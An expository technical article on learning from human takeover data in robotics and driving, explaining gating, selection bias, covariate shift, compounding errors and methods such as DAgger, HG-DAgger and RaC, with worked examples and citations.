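# Selection bias and distribution shift in training data from human takeovers

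## How takeover data are produced

Takeover data are recordings made while a person supervises a learning machine and takes the controls whenever something looks wrong. The machine, which may be a test car, a robot arm or a small drone, runs on its own most of the time. When the person steps in, they correct the problem and then hand control back. Engineers use the recordings to train the next version of the machine. This approach is attractive because it directs the person's effort to the machine's weaknesses and keeps somebody there to prevent a crash. But the person also decides which stretches of the machine's behaviour continue and which are cut short, so the recordings are not a fair sample of either the machine's behaviour or a good operator's.

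The agent is the learning machine, or strictly the software that picks its actions. The overseer is the person or program that watches the agent and can take control. A takeover, which many papers call an intervention, is an episode in which the overseer's control replaces the agent's. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-OIL* that most researchers develop their algorithms against simulated overseers, because experiments with real people are slow and expensive. Whether results from simulated overseers hold for people is often an open question.

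### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent chooses an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

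Real agents rarely get that much. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The agent received seven numbers: its distance from the median, its orientation, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The human driver saw a good deal more. Kelly and colleagues write $x_t$ for the full state, which the human can use, and $o_t$ for the agent's observation. Such a setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

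What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both depend on the policy. For example, a car close to the kerb is in a fairly good state if a careful driver steers from then on, but in a bad one if a drunk driver does. The value of a takeover at a given moment can be measured by the value gap, which is $Q$ for the overseer's action minus $Q$ for the agent's action in the same state.

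Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards in a log and fits a policy to recorded pairs of state and expert action, for instance by minimising the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes it as supervised learning applied to a sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to estimate $Q$ and then selects actions with a high $Q$. Learning about one policy from data produced by another is called off-policy learning, and learning from takeover data is nearly always off-policy.

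### One supervised run

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the procedure in its simplest form. Eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. On each step, the agent read the state and picked an action while the participant watched two camera views of the scene. If the participant did nothing, the arm carried out the agent's action (an autonomous step). If the participant moved the SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that turns small pushes into arm movements, the arm carried out the participant's action instead (a corrective action). Participants stepped in when they judged that the agent was failing or making too little progress. After each action, the task returned a reward if the arm had succeeded, and the software logged the step as a row.

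The 24 runs produced about 200,000 logged steps. About 40,000 of these, or a fifth, were corrective actions by people, and the rest came from an agent that was still learning. When Teegavarapu and colleagues moved to physical two-armed robots with a human overseer, the human share of training steps was 18 or 25 per cent on a bag-packing task and 11 or 24 per cent on a pouring task, depending on the learning algorithm. A dataset that contains both autonomous steps and corrective actions is called mixed-control data.

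In the real-car version of the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the overseer took control by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The collection was human-gated because the overseer decided when to make both switches. In robot-gated collection, the machine determines when control switches.

The decision to end a takeover also shapes the data. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that a manual handback depends on the operator's judgement and the timing of a button press, so the human segment can continue past the recovery into states that the agent already handles well. Its method instead returns control automatically once the state and the agent's proposed action are back within the range of the demonstrations. Across seven tasks, this gave a higher average success rate than manual switching, though the success rates alone cannot separate the effect of a cleaner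 handback from the other effects of automating the switch.

After the handback, the agent continues from a state that it might never have reached alone. In a simulated task, *RaC* (2025) compared ending the run at the handback with letting the agent carry on, and performance improved faster with more data when the run ended there. *RaC* suggests that this is because the later part of a continued run contains states shaped by both human and agent, which the agent would not visit on its own. The comparison did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the way the data are produced.

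What a takeover log should contain is not fully settled. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends keeping human and autonomous segments apart and recording what triggered each takeover, its outcome, and both the proposed and the executed actions. During a takeover the executed action is the overseer's, so if the agent's proposed action isn't stored, the value gap at that step is hard to recover, because one would need the exact version of the agent that was running at the time. Actual training sets often contain less. Kelly and colleagues started with a set of ordinary demonstrations and added only the steps under human control, as pairs of observation and human action. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), Zhu, Meger and Dudek store the state, the executed action, a flag for whether a takeover was triggered, and the overseer's threshold for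 every step. The threshold is how bad things had to look before that overseer would act. Few logs contain anything like it, and with human overseers, Zhu and colleagues got it by asking after each takeover.

The survey also counts a whole run as assisted if the overseer stepped in at any point, even when the agent finished the task by itself. Without this rule, a success rate would reflect both the agent's ability and the overseer's.

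### The gate and the mixture

The gate is the rule or probability that decides, at each step, who is in control. Write $g$ for the probability that the overseer is in control and $h_t$ for the recent history up to and including the present state. The policy that actually moves the machine is then

$$\pi_{\text{executed}}(a \mid h_t) = g(h_t)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid h_t) + \bigl(1 - g(h_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s_t).$$

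Suppose that in some situation the overseer takes control with probability 0.2 and then always steers left, while the agent steers left half the time. The machine steers left with probability $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. This matches neither the overseer's probability of 1 nor the agent's 0.5, because the behaviour policy, the policy that generated the data, is a mixture of the two.

Teegavarapu and colleagues write the formula in this form, with a gate that can depend on history. Kelly and colleagues use a simpler gate, which equals 1 when the state is outside a "permitted set" that the overseer considers safe and 0 when it is inside. DAgger, the earlier algorithm that they modified, uses a weighted coin toss as its gate, so the expert's action goes through with a fixed probability $\beta$ whatever the state. The coin toss doesn't depend on how well things are going, so knowing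 who was in control at a given step provides no information about that step. With a human gate, the overseer's control indicates that the overseer thought things had gone wrong, and a learner can exploit this information or be harmed by it.

A second difference is that the designer of a coin toss knows $\beta$, while nobody knows $g$ in human-gated collection. The log records only the gate's outcome at each step, a 0 or a 1, so anyone who needs the probability behind it has to estimate it from a model of the overseer. Some of these models make the gate depend on the value of the agent's action or on recent progress. The agent also changes between rounds of training, and the overseer may come to trust it more, so a log pooled across rounds comes from a series of mixtures.

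Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses a mixture of the same form to study a different question, whether a person's interruptions bias what an agent learns. Its gate gives the probability that the agent is diverted once someone has pressed the stop button, and does not model the press itself. In the paper's example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns 0. If the robot treats those shutdowns as part of its task, going outside looks worse than it is, and the robot has more reason to stay in and sort boxes.

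In the warehouse example, the logged returns result from the agent and the overseer acting together, so a learner that treats them as the agent's own will misjudge the agent's actions. Here the overseer makes an action look worse. In driving or manipulation, the overseer more often rescues the agent, which makes a careless action look better than it is. Discarding the interrupted runs does not solve the problem, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to introduce a bias. In the warehouse, it would leave only the trips on which it did not rain.

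### A lane with two overseers

We can count these effects in a small invented example. A car can be at offset 0 (the centre of its lane), 1, 2 or 3, and it crashes if it goes beyond 3. On each step, the agent drifts outward by one offset with probability 0.1 and otherwise holds its position. Overseer A takes over when the car reaches offset 2, and overseer B when it reaches offset 3. Both steer back by one offset per step and return control at 0.

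With a drift probability of 0.1, the agent spends 10 steps on average at each offset before moving on. A cycle under A therefore has 20 autonomous steps on average (10 at offset 0 and 10 at offset 1) and 2 human ones. Under B it has 30 and 3. The end of a typical cycle under A would look like this in a log that keeps both actions:

| Step | Offset | Agent's proposed action | Executed action | In control |
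|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | hold | hold | agent |
| 20 | 1 | drift outward | drift outward | agent |
| 21 | 2 | hold | steer back | overseer |
| 22 | 1 | hold | steer back | overseer |
| 23 | 0 | hold | hold | agent |

At offset 1 the agent is in control on step 20 and the overseer on step 22. No gate that looks only at the current offset can produce this. A's gate needs one bit of memory, whether a takeover is already under way, and this is the simplest reason for letting $g$ depend on history. (Zhu and colleagues give another: their overseer adds up the agent's errors over a window of recent steps and acts when the sum passes the threshold.)

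The human share of the data is one step in eleven for both overseers. But with the same agent, A takes over about 45 times per thousand steps and B about 30. Anyone who measured the agent's skill by takeover count would conclude that it drives better for B. *Physical AI* makes the related point that fewer takeovers need not mean improvement if failures go up.

### Selection bias, covariate shift and confounding

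Selection bias arises when the thing being learned affects whether a case is recorded or labeled. Without human takeovers, the agent in the lane would crash after 40 steps on average. Neither log contains a crash, so a learner that estimated the risk by counting crashes would put it at zero.

Covariate shift is a difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it encounters when it runs. A policy cloned only from A's corrective actions is trained only at offsets 1 and 2, but it starts every run at offset 0.

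A confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the overseer's decisions and the outcome. Suppose A takes over early whenever a lorry pulls alongside, but the log doesn't record lorries. Takeovers will then precede more near misses than autonomous driving does, and A will look like a dangerous driver.

These problems can all occur in one dataset, and they need different repairs. Collecting more data from the same overseer won't supply the missing crashes or lorries. Reweighting the steps can correct an uneven distribution of states if every relevant state appears at least sometimes, but it can't add states that the overseer never allowed.

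The following sections first explain how an agent's errors compound and the case for letting an overseer take control. They then cover which states the log contains, the gate that determines when the overseer takes over, and what can be inferred when the overseer does nothing. Next they discuss the complications caused by late takeovers, unequal thresholds and information that only the overseer has. They then describe attempts to correct for these problems by reweighting imitation learning and by off-policy reinforcement learning.

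## Compounding errors and the case for letting the overseer take control

The simplest way to train an agent is behaviour cloning from an expert who does the task alone. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic argument against relying on this method alone. Supervised learning normally assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A cloned policy violates this assumption as soon as it runs, because its actions determine which states it reaches next.

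### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose the expert keeps a car exactly in the centre of its lane. While the car is centred, the clone has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of steering wrongly on each step. The first wrong move takes the car off-centre, where the recording has no examples. In the worst case, the clone then errs on every remaining step.

Let the run last $T$ steps (the horizon), and let each step cost at most 1. The chance that the clone makes a mistake at some point while following the expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$. That mistake can spoil at most $T$ steps. If $J$ is a policy's expected total cost over the run, then

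$$J(\text{clone}) - J(\text{expert}) \le T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon.$$

The table compares a clone that recovers immediately from every mistake with one that never recovers. In both cases, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, which is a little over three minutes of driving at five decisions a second.

| Horizon $T$ | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
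|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 187 | 400 |

Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the damage if the clone can't recover. The bound is about twice the true figure here because it assumes every mistake affects the whole run, while the first mistake happens, on average, about halfway through. Ross and Bagnell also constructed an imitation problem in which the damage does grow with $T^2\varepsilon$, so no better bound holds for every problem. The bound still describes a worst case, and it assumes $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, which is an important assumption.

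### DAgger

If the clone fails for lack of examples in the states that it reaches, an obvious remedy is to collect examples there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a first policy.
2. Run the current policy. On each step, let the expert's action replace the policy's with probability $\beta$.
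3. Have the expert label every state on the run with the action that it would take there, whoever was in control.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The probability $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls each round. In the simplest version, it drops to 0 after the first round, so from then on the expert only provides labels.

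To see why this can help, imagine that the policy drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Now let the policy drive one step more. The only change is who acts on that step, so the extra cost is the value gap in that state, with the expert in control afterwards. Suppose the gap is never larger than $u$, and that the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the policy itself visits. Each of the $T$ swaps then adds at most $u\varepsilon$ on average, which gives

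$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

This bound is linear in $T$ if $u$ doesn't grow with $T$. This recoverability condition holds if the expert can repair any single mistake within a few steps. With $u = 5$ and the earlier numbers, the bound is 0.5, compared with 100 for cloning. But if one wrong move can send the car over a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$ again.

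The guarantee has other conditions. It covers only the best policy in the sequence, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. It also assumes a strongly convex training loss and unlimited data in each round. With limited data, the version Ross and colleagues prove needs a number of rounds that grows with $u^2T^2$. Finally, $\varepsilon$ has to be achievable. If no policy the learner can represent matches the expert in the states it visits, the bound multiplies $T$ by a large error. For this reason, *Physical AI* treats the result as conditional on achievable loss at those states.

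DAgger worked well on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person labeled each game image with the correct steering, and a simple linear controller learned from these labels to drive on a track the kart could fall off. A controller trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected about 1,000 labels per round, and after 15 rounds its kart no longer fell off the track.

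In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so it never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger's policies reached those positions themselves and eventually learned to escape. Halving $\beta$ each round worked slightly better than dropping it straight to 0. The policies traveled an average distance of 3,030 rather than 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that letting the expert act now and then made the data more varied, because without its help the early policies filled the data with views of the same obstacle.

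### From labelling to taking control

A planning program can label a state without controlling the game, but a person finds this much harder. With $\beta = 0$, a human driver turns a wheel that has no effect on the car and so can't feel whether a correction was too strong. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, control switches at random from one step to the next, which feels to the driver like lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues warn that people adapt their behaviour under such conditions, citing research on pilots who overcorrect when they sense they have lost authority over the aircraft. The labels may then differ from what the same person would do when really driving. Letting a half-trained policy move a real car is also a safety problem. A larger $\beta$ eases both problems but brings the data closer to the expert's own path, and at $\beta = 1$ DAgger is behaviour cloning.

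Their human-gated alternative, HG-DAgger, leaves the overseer in control for the whole of each takeover. To test it, they started three methods from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human-labelled steps. Each method then added about 2,000 human labels in each of five rounds, although HG-DAgger added fewer in the last round because its policy rarely needed help by then. The obstacle cars stood about 30 metres apart in randomly chosen lanes. For ordinary DAgger, $\beta$ was 0.85 in the first round and fell by 15 per cent each round, so the human still controlled about 44 per cent of steps in the fifth.

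In simulation, with eight test layouts, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the human had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag was spoiling the labels by then. The experiment can't confirm this, because HG-DAgger changed both the quality of the labels and which states received them.

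Kelly and colleagues ran the road test in a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over five layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. Over that distance, the difference between one collision and none means little, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing.

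HG-DAgger also estimates where the trained policy is unsafe. The agent consists of several neural networks trained on the same data, and their outputs tend to disagree in states where data are scarce. Kelly and colleagues call the size of this disagreement the agent's "doubt". The software records the doubt at the start of each takeover. It sets a risk threshold by averaging only the last quarter of these records, because those takeovers interrupted policies closest to the final one.

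When the simulated car started in states below this threshold, the policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre, compared with 7.5 when it started above it. Road departures rose from 0.6 to 12.1 per kilometre. In a separate check on 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best value for telling free road from occupied space.

So the takeovers carry usable information about risk, but the estimate also depends on the overseer's threshold for stepping in. An overseer who waits longer will probably step in at higher levels of doubt, and the software will classify more states as safe as a result. The average also excludes moments when doubt was high but the overseer did nothing.

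### What the human gate does to the guarantee

Kelly and colleagues support HG-DAgger with experiments but prove no bound for it. DAgger's bound doesn't apply, because it requires a small error across all the states the policy visits, and HG-DAgger leaves the agent's autonomous steps unlabelled.

We can see the loss by splitting the earlier argument in two. Suppose the overseer ignores faults as long as they look minor, so that in the states they tolerate the value gap is at most some small amount $\delta$. In the remaining states the gap is at most $u$, and the policy has learned the corrections with error $\varepsilon$. Adding up the $T$ swaps as before gives

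$$J(\text{policy}) - J(\text{expert}) \le T(\delta + u\varepsilon).$$

With $T = 1{,}000$, $u = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the corrections contribute at most 0.5. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the tolerated faults contribute up to 10, 20 times as much. More takeover data from the same overseer would reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

Even this weaker bound assumes that the overseer recognises every costly state and that $\varepsilon$ holds in the states the agent will reach when nobody is watching. We can't confirm either assumption from the log. In the lane example, overseer A always steers back from offset 2, so A's log contains no action at offset 3. One missed correction after deployment would take the car there. *Physical AI* states that adding corrections to the dataset helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

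### Three regimes of covariate shift

How much any of this matters depends on how badly cloning does. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner's policy class can represent the expert and whether the expert visits, at least occasionally, every state that the learner will reach. The paper measures the second condition by the density ratio, which is how many times more often the learner visits a state than the expert does, and writes $C$ for its largest value.

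| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Largest density ratio | Bound on cloning's extra cost | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | any | falls to zero with unlimited data | more demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | no | finite, $C$ | the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ | stored demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | no | infinite | $T^2\varepsilon$ | the expert, available during training |

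With $C = 20$ and the same numbers as before, the bound for cloning in the Goldilocks regime is 10, compared with 0.5 for DAgger and 100 for cloning in the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues show that a learner in the Goldilocks regime can reduce the cost to the order of $T\varepsilon$ without consulting the expert again. It runs its policy in a simulator to see which states it visits, then gives more weight to the demonstrations from those states. Such reweighting doesn't work in the hard regime, because the learner visits states that the expert never entered and for which there are no demonstrations.

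They also found that many standard test problems are easy. Given 25 expert demonstrations, cloning scored 500 out of 500 on balancing a pole, and on a simulated walking task it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. It did worse on a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, although results varied widely between runs. These benchmarks are therefore poor evidence about whether errors compound. The experts were also trained programs rather than people. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications.

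Imitating a human driver who has a full view of the road is probably not in the easy regime for an agent that receives only seven numbers, since the agent can't reproduce decisions that depend on things it doesn't see. Whether the problem is in the Goldilocks regime or the hard one then depends on whether the demonstrations include states close to failure, which good drivers rarely enter. An overseer who lets the agent drive until it is in trouble and then recovers will record actions in those states, which may move the problem towards the Goldilocks regime. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for takeovers, but it applies only to the states the overseer lets the agent reach.

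### Causal confusion or feedback

Extra information can make a cloned policy worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the standard example. A driving policy receives a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recorded driving, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives alone, it doesn't start braking, because the light stays off until something else applies the brakes.

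de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, diagnosed this as "causal misidentification", in which the learner mistakes an effect of the expert's action for its cause. They proposed to look for the true causes of the expert's actions. They saw signs of the problem in natural imitation tasks, but had tested the remedy only in simpler synthetic versions.

Spencer and colleagues reject the diagnosis. They argue that the learner in these experiments could observe the previous state and action, so neither was an unrecorded confounder. Cloning would find the right policy, they argue, if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy class able to represent the expert. On their account, the learner has too little data or too restricted a model, and its errors are concentrated in the rare moments when the right action changes. It relies on the previous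 action because that usually predicts the next one, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. They report that cloning did reasonably well on such tasks when they repeated earlier experiments with better optimisation and different models.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) offers a way to keep the causal description. The hazard that made the driver brake can serve as a hidden confounder, since it affects both the braking and the light. The disagreement is partly about what to count as a variable. In practice, it matters whether the agent can observe the hazard. If it can, broader data can teach it to respond to the hazard. Spencer and colleagues seem to have the better explanation in that case, and they agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data when the agent can't observe the hazard.

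The feedback mechanism is a particular risk with takeover data. Once an overseer starts to steer back, the next several actions are usually the same, so the rule "repeat the last action" fits a log of corrections very well. An agent that learns this rule may complete a recovery only after someone else has started it.

### Does the horizon really matter?

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is correct, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that people have often drawn too strong a conclusion from it. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the expert's action. Where earlier work counted errors step by step, they look at the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, that probability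 is at most of order

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner considers. If the learner uses the same network at every step, the expression needn't grow with the length of the run. Longer demonstrations contain more information about a fixed policy, so the error per step falls as the horizon grows.

The earlier clone had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong in 1,000 steps. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, doubling the horizon doubled that chance and quadrupled the bound, from 100 to 400. On this analysis, the same number of runs, each twice as long, can leave the chance at 10 per cent, so the bound only doubles, to 200. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions no interactive method can beat this for every policy class, even when the expert can easily recover from mistakes.

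The result depends on the learner being able to represent the expert exactly, which is the easy case. In the experiments, the experts were trained neural networks and the clones had the same architecture, so this condition held by design. The gap between the clones' performance and the experts' did not grow noticeably with the horizon on a walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

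Human overseers also vary in what they do, and the theoretical results are worse for such experts. When rewards accrue on every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even with interaction. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected return by much.

Foster and colleagues do find cases in which interaction helps greatly. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that is hard to learn, but any mistake is easy to fix on the second step. A learner trained only on recordings has to learn that pattern. DAgger can get the first step wrong, see what the expert does next and learn the easy correction. The benefit comes from how hard each action is to represent, since errors have almost no room to compound over two steps. Takeovers could help in the same way, as long as the overseer lets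 the first mistake happen.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) finds that interaction lets the learner manage with a less expressive model, provided it also estimates the value of actions. As the researchers shrank the learner's network, their interactive, value-based method outperformed both an interactive method that only copied actions and a value-based method that only used recordings. HG-DAgger copies actions without estimating their values, so it may miss some of this benefit.

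Compounding errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles and arm movements are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for simple kinds of learned policy, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the expert and the physical system are both smooth and stable. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 5 per cent per step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can avoid exponential growth in every case.

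This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), their analysis requires the learner to match the expert's distribution of actions in a very strict sense, which isn't feasible for continuous actions even when the expert is deterministic. For example, a clone that steers 0.1 degrees off does not match the expert's action. The paper studies two changes to cloning that need no overseer: executing short sequences of actions without replanning, and adding exploration while the expert demonstrates. Takeovers are therefore one of several ways to control compounding errors, and a fair test of their value would compare them with these methods as well as with plain cloning.

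Some empirical evidence also supports interaction when the expert knows more than the learner. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared learners with and without DAgger-style interaction, using the same budget of 4,000 simulated episodes. Interaction lowered the average cost with every type of expert, and it helped most when the expert had full information. This is encouraging for takeovers because human overseers also often have information the learner lacks. But DAgger obtains a label in every state the learner visits, while an overseer who decides when to step in supplies far fewer.

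## Which states takeover data cover

The labels from takeovers also come from a different set of states than DAgger's. Let $d(s)$ be the share of all steps that the machine spends in state $s$ while agent and overseer run it together. Let $g(s)$ be the share of those steps on which the overseer is in control. The share of the human labels that come from $s$ is then

$$\ell(s) = \frac{g(s)\,d(s)}{\sum_{s'} g(s')\,d(s')}.$$

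A state gets no labels if either $g(s)$ or $d(s)$ is zero, and the lane with two overseers has an example of each.

| Offset | Share of all steps under A | Share of A's labels | Share of all steps under B | Share of B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | 45% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 33% |

For A, $g$ is zero at the centre and $d$ is zero at offset 3. Somebody could label the recorded steps at the centre later, but the recording has no steps at offset 3 to label.

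### Rescue without avoidance

Every label from A is "steer back". A policy cloned from these labels alone has no example of holding a steady course, so it would probably turn the wheel even at the centre and steer the car away from it. HG-DAgger avoids this by keeping its initial demonstrations in the training set.

But ordinary demonstrations don't necessarily fix the fault that led to the takeovers. Suppose retraining teaches the agent to steer back at offsets 1 and 2 but leaves its behaviour at the centre unchanged, with a 10 per cent chance of drifting outward on each step. The car now leaves the centre about 91 times per thousand steps. Before retraining it did so about 45 times, because it spent longer at offset 1 before anyone brought it back. The car also no longer reaches offset 2, so A has no reason to take over, and further rounds of collection with A would add no labels and leave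 the drift at the centre uncorrected.

The remaining fault is harmless in this lane. It would matter more if each departure caused harm or if the rescue sometimes failed.

One way to cover ordinary states is to treat the agent's uninterrupted steps as good examples. *RaC* does this only for whole runs that the agent finished without help. In simulation, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, trained on autonomous segments from any run. Doing the same on two real robot tasks made the policy worse, probably because the real robot's autonomous behaviour was poorer. They then drew half of each training sample from takeovers and half from the original demonstrations. So an uninterrupted step is not a reliable substitute for a human label, at least while the agent is weak.

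### After control changes hands

A takeover also moves the machine away from the states the agent would have reached. In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that only the first few transitions after the switch directly supervise the agent's mistakes, and that later ones record a competent person continuing from a situation they have already improved. They use this argument to motivate their method and do not measure how quickly the change happens, which must depend on the task.

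The problem does not appear in the lane example because the example describes the car only by its offset, and a real car also has a heading. A labels offset 1 when the car is already turning towards the centre, but the agent driving alone usually reaches offset 1 while drifting outward. If the state includes heading, A's only labels for a car drifting outward come from offset 2, and half of the labels cover a recovery that the agent did not start.

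*RaC* examines what people do during takeovers on long manipulation tasks, and divides the human actions into two kinds of segment. Suppose that the takeover starts at step $t$. A recovery segment ends in a state of the kind that the original demonstrations visited before step $t$. A correction segment ends in a state of the kind that they visited after step $t$. If a robot has jammed a hanger against a shirt collar, pulling the hanger back out is a recovery, and working it through the collar is a correction. (Both kinds of segment consist of corrective actions in the wider sense.)

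When people are free to choose how to intervene, they mostly push the task forward. On a simulated assembly task, conventional takeover data contained one frame of recovery for every three of correction, and the ratio fell to about one in ten in later rounds. Recoveries are also rare in ordinary demonstrations. *RaC* found at least one recovery in 3.68 per cent of episodes, and at least one correction in 16.58 per cent, in a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

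*RaC* changes the mixture with two rules for the operator:

1. On taking over, first bring the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current sub-task from there.
2. End the run as soon as the takeover is over.

The operator's screen shows a heat map of where the grippers went in the original demonstrations, to help with the first rule. With both rules in force, the ratio of recovery to correction stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. This result follows more or less directly from the instructions, so it is less interesting than whether the resulting policy improves.

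*RaC* expects it to, because a jammed hanger can go back to many acceptable positions but through the collar in only a few ways. Recovery should therefore need less precision and less data. Once the agent can recover, it can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, attempts are independent and recovery always works, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.5$, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. Retrying does not help when the first failure cannot be undone, as when the robot drops a glass.

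On a real shirt-hanging task, *RaC*'s policy succeeded in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system from another group reached 75 per cent on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which *RaC* estimates at 89 hours. The success rates are too close to separate with 60 trials, so the claimed advantage is that *RaC* needed less data, but the two studies also used different robots and policy networks. *RaC*'s comparison on its own robot is more informative. It found at least a twofold gain in data efficiency over full demonstrations, considerably less than the cross-laboratory figures suggest. *RaC* also outperformed HG-DAgger-style takeovers across its real tasks, with the same training objective.

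Neither arm of the experiment on ending runs early used the first rule, so the benefit it found for the second rule doesn't depend on recovering first. But stopping early also delays coverage of later sub-tasks. If the agent usually fails at the second of five sub-tasks, the operator will supply few labels for the fifth until later rounds. *RaC* accepts this delay because work on the early sub-tasks helps the agent reach the later ones in its own way.

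The trained policies seem to have learned to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them. In simulation, their successful runs were longer than those of policies trained by other methods, because they contained more retries. Across rounds of training, the average number of recoveries in successful runs rose with the success rate. *RaC* compares this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. The comparison is suggestive, but later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from retrying.

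Recovery segments also undo progress. An imitation learner copies them anyway, which is useful here, but the log is not a record of the best action in each state.

### Blending the two controllers

The usual gate executes either the overseer's action or the agent's. Smith and colleagues combine them during a takeover:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-w)\,a_{\text{human}} + w\,a_{\text{agent}}.$$

If the overseer's action would move the arm 10 millimetres to the left, the agent's would move it 2 millimetres to the right, and $w$ is 0.5, the arm moves 4 millimetres to the left. Setting $w$ to 0 gives HG-DAgger's gate. The software raises $w$ when the two actions point the same way and when the current observation resembles the training data, and lowers it when the overseer pushes harder. During takeovers, $w$ averaged 0.50 for trained demonstrators and 0.57 for novices. The robot executes the blended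 action, and the next policy learns from it.

The overseer still decides when a takeover starts, so blending leaves that part of the selection in place. Blending is meant to reduce the second shift by keeping the robot closer to states in the agent's training data.

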